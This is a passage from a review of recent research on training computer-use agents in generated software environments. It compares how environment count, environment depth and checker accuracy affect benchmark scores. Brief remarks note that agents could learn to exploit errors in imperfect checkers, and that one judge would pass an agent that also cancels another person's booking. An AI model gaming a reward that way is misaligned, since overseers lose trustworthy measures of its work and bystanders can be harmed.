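Wang and colleagues tested that separately. Because reinforcement learning would have cost too much, they trained the smaller model to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful attempts. They compared three training sets, again testing on OSWorld-Verified.

| | 3,000 trajectories | 6,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| **10 environments** | 300 per environment | Not tested |
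| **80 environments** | About 38 per environment | 75 per environment |

With 3,000 trajectories, going from 10 to 80 environments raised the score modestly. Doubling the trajectories across the 80 environments raised it substantially more.

The team concludes that more trajectories can't substitute for more diverse environments, but it didn't train an agent on 10 environments with 6,000 trajectories, which is needed to test that claim. If that agent had matched the one trained on 80 environments with 6,000 trajectories, the extra environments would have been unnecessary. The team notes that the agent trained on the broadest set of environments beat the one trained on the narrowest with only a quarter as many trajectories per environment, but it also had twice as many trajectories in total.

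The training environments in this experiment came from the collection of mock web applications, while OSWorld-Verified tests desktop software. Even a modest gain from variety is interesting, because the extra websites presumably had little in common with the benchmark. For the same reason, the experiment may underestimate how much a wider range of desktop programs would help.

### What produced ScaleCUA's 68.7%

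Lv and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on VeriGen's pool of nearly 3,000 tasks, and its OSWorld score rose from 41.8% to 68.7%. Two other models of similar size reached 66.5% and 67.7%. Qwen3.5-9B's score falls between those of the two trained CUA-Gym models, which are both larger and were trained on more tasks.

Some of this improvement came from the training method. Frontier Sampling sends more attempts to tasks that the agent completes about half the time. Visual Context Segmentation cuts long attempts into pieces that keep only recent screenshots, which made training 2.83 times as fast. Lv and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time:

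| Version | OSWorld score |
|---|---:|
| Full system | 68.7% |
| Without tasks made from the agent's earlier attempts | 64.6% |
| Without Frontier Sampling | 63.7% |
| Without Visual Context Segmentation | 62.2% |
| Without any VeriGen tasks | 43.9% |

The 24.8-point drop in the last row reflects the loss of all training, because the model can't be trained without the tasks. The 43.9% is therefore the team's own measurement of the original model. Removing Frontier Sampling lowered the score by 5.0 points, and removing Visual Context Segmentation lowered it by 6.5. If those effects add up, the tasks with ordinary training would account for about 13 points, but the team didn't test a version with both removed.

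Lv and colleagues added tasks made by splitting up the agent's failures and combining its successes. The clearest measure of what these tasks contributed is the rise from 64.6% to 68.7%. The tasks suited the agent's current ability as well as enlarging the pool, so the 4.1-point gain can't be attributed to the number of tasks alone.

VeriGen also generated tasks for all ten of OSWorld's application domains and for the six domains of ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software. The 9-billion-parameter agent scored 54.0% on ScienceBoard, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6's 52.7%. This is a strong result for a developer who knows which programs an agent will use, but it gives little evidence about how the agent would perform on other programs.

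The result also shows that training can work well with imperfect checkers. Experts reviewed ten attempts per application domain and agreed with VeriGen's checkers on 82.5% of them. The agent still improved by about 25 points on OSWorld's own checkers, so it probably couldn't learn to exploit most of those errors.

### Lower scores on OpenComputer

If agents mainly learn the software they practise on, they should do worse on other software. The scores of two small specialised models seem to show this.

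In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tens of thousands of generated tasks in desktop applications such as browsers, word processors and spreadsheets. The tasks used a format compatible with OSWorld's, but the team removed any that copied the benchmark's instructions, starting configurations or checkers. The 8-billion-parameter EvoCUA-8B scored 46.1% on OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 50 steps, up from 30.6% with 100 steps for the model it started from.

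Wei and colleagues then tested EvoCUA-8B and other models on OpenComputer's 33 applications.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer, tasks completed | OpenComputer, average credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 27.8% |
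| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 31.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that models like EvoCUA-8B and GUI-OWL-1.5-8B generalise poorly between benchmarks. The table doesn't show that specialised training caused this in EvoCUA-8B, because Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model of similar size, lost an even larger share of its score between the two benchmarks. EvoCUA-8B also scored higher than Qwen3.5-9B on both.

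GUI-OWL-1.5-8B's scores are better evidence of narrow learning. The model scored 10.5 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B on OSWorld-Verified but 2.1 points lower on OpenComputer. It trailed Qwen3.5-27B by four points on OSWorld-Verified and by 27 on OpenComputer.

Harder tasks could explain much of the general pattern. OpenComputer's generator favours workflows with many steps and rejects trivial ones. Harder tasks should hurt weak models more than strong ones, and GPT-5.4 lost only 6.7 points.

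The scoring rule also lowers completion rates, because an agent must pass every check to complete a task, and tasks have 6.9 checks on average. An agent with an independent 72.5% chance of passing each check would complete about 11% of tasks. But EvoCUA-8B earned 38.1% of the available credit, so it usually missed much more than a final detail. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B also scores below Qwen3.5-9B on average credit, so the scoring rule doesn't explain why their order changed.

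Another possible cause is the harness, the software that sends screenshots to a model and carries out its actions. Wei and colleagues took the OSWorld-Verified scores from public reports but ran OpenComputer themselves. A small model may do badly if the prompt, screenshot history or action format differs from what it was trained on. EvoCUA-8B averaged 67 steps per OpenComputer task and GUI-OWL-1.5-8B averaged 74, compared with 19 for GPT-5.4. The two small models may have been repeating actions, possibly because of the harness or the unfamiliar software.

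Specialised training can also damage general abilities. EvoCUA-8B scored 62.1% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, compared with 74.1% for the model it started from. Its accuracy at locating things on a screen fell from 90.1% to 85.2% on one test. Xue and colleagues blame the general-purpose data they mixed into training, which differed in style from the original model's. Better general-purpose data might help on unfamiliar software without any new environments.

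Breaking down the OpenComputer results by application could help explain the gap. Some of its programs, such as LibreOffice, are also in OSWorld, while others, such as darktable, are not. If EvoCUA-8B and GUI-OWL-1.5-8B fell behind general-purpose models mainly on the programs that aren't in OSWorld, and the tasks were similarly difficult, narrow training would be the likely cause.

### Echoverse's case for depth

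*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta et al., 2026), a Microsoft Research report from July, argues that the number of environments matters less than what agents can do in them. The report calls an environment deep if agents can complete every workflow its tasks require and each workflow leaves a result that can be checked. A booking site where agents can't set the number of guests is shallow for booking tasks, however many pages it has.

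Coding agents build each application from a list of workflows. They turn the workflows into testable claims, such as how data should change, and repair the application until at least 95% of the claims hold. Another agent operates the interface and reads the source code and database to check that each task is possible. This check can keep a task that no current model can complete, whereas CUA-Gym's trial runs discard tasks that Claude never makes progress on.

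Echoverse has twelve environments. Ten imitate whole applications, including an online bank, a code-hosting site and a forum with 2.55 million comments. The other two each give agents practice with one kind of control. One has date pickers in 100 different interfaces, and the other has search filters in 200.

As in Fara-1.5, a language model checks a list of changes to the database. But this judge looks only for the required change, so an agent that makes the right booking and also cancels somebody else's could pass.

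GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B learned to imitate the 21,009 attempts that passed. The live-site tests in the table used a browser service that avoids many of the blocks websites place on automated visitors.

| Test | Before training | After training | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Echoverse, average of 14 test sets | 36.5% | 67.1% | 80.7% |
| Unseen kinds of date picker | 34.0% | 52.0% | 94.7% |
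| Unseen kinds of search filter | 62.8% | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| WebVoyager, live websites | 66.5% | 71.5% | not reported |
| Online-Mind2Web, live websites | 40.5% | 43.4% | not reported |

Twelve of the 14 test sets come from environments or controls the model had practised on, so the rise to 67.1% mostly measures learning in familiar software. The gains on live websites were 5.0 and 2.9 points, or 4.7 and 7.7 points without the browser service. Pandya and colleagues had expected modest gains because these benchmarks mostly involve finding information on public sites, while Echoverse focuses on tasks that change data behind a login.

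The gains on unseen controls are large, but they may not come from practising a particular control. In a separate experiment, training only on date pickers raised the score on unseen search filters to 82.1%, almost as high as the 84.1% from training on filters. Pandya and colleagues think the two skills reinforce each other. The model may also have learned a more basic skill that both sets of generated pages require, such as knowing when to submit a form.

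### Shallow copies of two websites

To test the effect of depth directly, Pandya and colleagues built a shallow and a deep version of two live sites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face. They trained one model on the shallow versions and another on the deep ones, then tested both on the real sites.

| Live site | Before training | After shallow training | After deep training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
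| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

There is very little evidence for the claim that a shallow environment can be worse than no training. With about 40 Allrecipes tasks, the fall from 80% to 75% would be only two tasks. The 17-point gain on Hugging Face is larger, but it represents about six of 37 tasks.

The shallow and deep versions differed in their tasks as well as their depth. Tasks in the shallow versions were short and self-contained, while in the deep ones early actions affected later steps. The deep model also ran out of steps less often on Hugging Face, possibly because it had practiced on longer tasks. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the training sets weren't matched trajectory for trajectory, and they don't treat the result as an estimate of how much depth helps.

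### Repairing one environment

Pandya and colleagues also use failed attempts to find faults in the environments. In EchoStay, their lodging site, agents couldn't reliably set the number of guests, so many correct bookings could never register. Repairing the guest control raised the completable share of those bookings from 48% to 78%. After two rounds of work on EchoStay, the model trained on it scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%.

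However, each model was tested in its own version of EchoStay, so the repair changed the test as well as the training. The repaired test may be easier, since some tasks that were impossible in the first version became possible in the second. In the main results, the original model scored 20.5% on EchoStay with almost no training, higher than the 16.2% after training on the first version.

Pandya and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of the repair because the environment, tasks and checker all change together. They could still test both trained models on the repaired version. If the model trained on the faulty version also scored close to 38.5%, most of the apparent gain would come from the easier test.

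Other repairs show that the number of environments or tasks is a poor guide to how many give usable rewards. In EchoChat, a messaging application, the checker no longer matched the data, so only 34% of tasks could be graded. Realigning the two raised this to 99%. In the forum, repairing the interface and speeding up page loading raised the number of successes in one group of 37 tasks from 0 to 36.

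Echoverse also works for reinforcement learning. Training on 353 tasks in five of its environments raised the score on 125 held-out tasks in the same environments from 58.8% to 68.0%, or about 12 more successes. The reward combined the database check with a model judge that scored each step, so the result doesn't show what the database check would have achieved alone.

### Volume first, variety later

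Echoverse provides some of the evidence missing from CUA-Gym's comparison of 10 and 80 environments. Using all twelve Echoverse environments, Pandya and colleagues increased the number of trajectories from 6,400 to 20,000. The average score inside Echoverse kept rising, but the WebVoyager score hardly changed (54.8% to 55.6%) and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. When they added environments instead, the WebVoyager score was highest with all twelve.

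The larger sets of environments may also have contained more trajectories. But extra trajectories had stopped helping on live sites, so they alone are unlikely to explain the improvement. In CUA-Gym, doubling the trajectories helped more than adding environments. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because CUA-Gym's largest set had 6,000 trajectories, slightly fewer than the number at which Echoverse's live-site scores stopped improving.

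A much larger experiment with a different kind of agent found a similar pattern. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, studied agents that call functions in code and never look at a screen. They generated 64 applications and varied three quantities separately:

N = A × T × S

Here N is the total number of tasks, A the number of applications, T the number of instructions per application and S the number of starting databases per instruction. The study trained 849 models by imitation and tested them on benchmarks with other tools. With larger training budgets, adding applications or starting databases became more useful than writing more instructions for the same applications.

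Szot and colleagues fitted a formula to these results and used it to predict the scores of their most expensive runs, which they had left out of the fit. Its average error was 0.029 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. This is the strongest evidence here that variety has an effect separate from the number of tasks. These agents call functions that return exact data as text, so they never have to find a small button or recognise an unfamiliar menu. Variety might matter even more for agents that do.

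Two other studies of tool-calling agents suggest that adding environments helps less as their number grows. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with about 2,000, with the largest gains before 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, as expected, since the second step added fewer environments. Its 85 environments and 2,575 tasks produced better results than much larger sets from other projects, so quality can matter more than number.

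*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports steady improvement in agents that use a screen as the number of generated phone-app environments rose from 240 to 969. But each environment contains one task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more tasks. The same system also generated the test environments, so the results don't show whether the agents improved on real apps.

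### An experiment to separate number, depth and reward quality

A better experiment would vary the three factors independently. Researchers could train the same model on 10 or 80 environments, in shallow or deep versions, with either the generated checkers or checkers that people had audited and corrected. Each of the eight combinations should use the same training method and the same total number of attempts. A few extra runs with twice as many attempts, including some on only 10 environments, would show whether more attempts can make up for fewer environments.

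The shallow and deep versions should have tasks of similar length. In a shallow booking site, a reservation could appear on the confirmation page without changing which rooms are available later. The researchers should also repeat the 10-environment runs with different sets of ten, because a single set might resemble the test software by chance.

The test should use real applications that none of the agents trained on, run every agent in the same harness, and have humans check the scoring. If about half the attempts succeeded, measuring the difference between two agents to within three percentage points would take roughly 2,100 tasks per agent. Running both agents on the same tasks could reduce that number.

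Running all eight combinations three times each would take 24 training runs, or about 550,000 GPU-hours if each run needed the 23,000 that CUA-Gym's smaller model did. Researchers could start with imitation, which takes much less compute, and use reinforcement learning only for the combinations that differ most. But imitation from filtered successes would hide some of the harm from bad checkers, because the agent couldn't discover and exploit their errors during training.

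If Wang and colleagues are right, agents trained on 80 environments should do better on the unseen applications even with the same number of attempts. Pandya and colleagues think additional shallow environments add noise, so if they are right, this advantage should appear mainly with deep environments. If corrected checkers improved the agents more than either change, developers would do better to audit their existing rewards before building more software.
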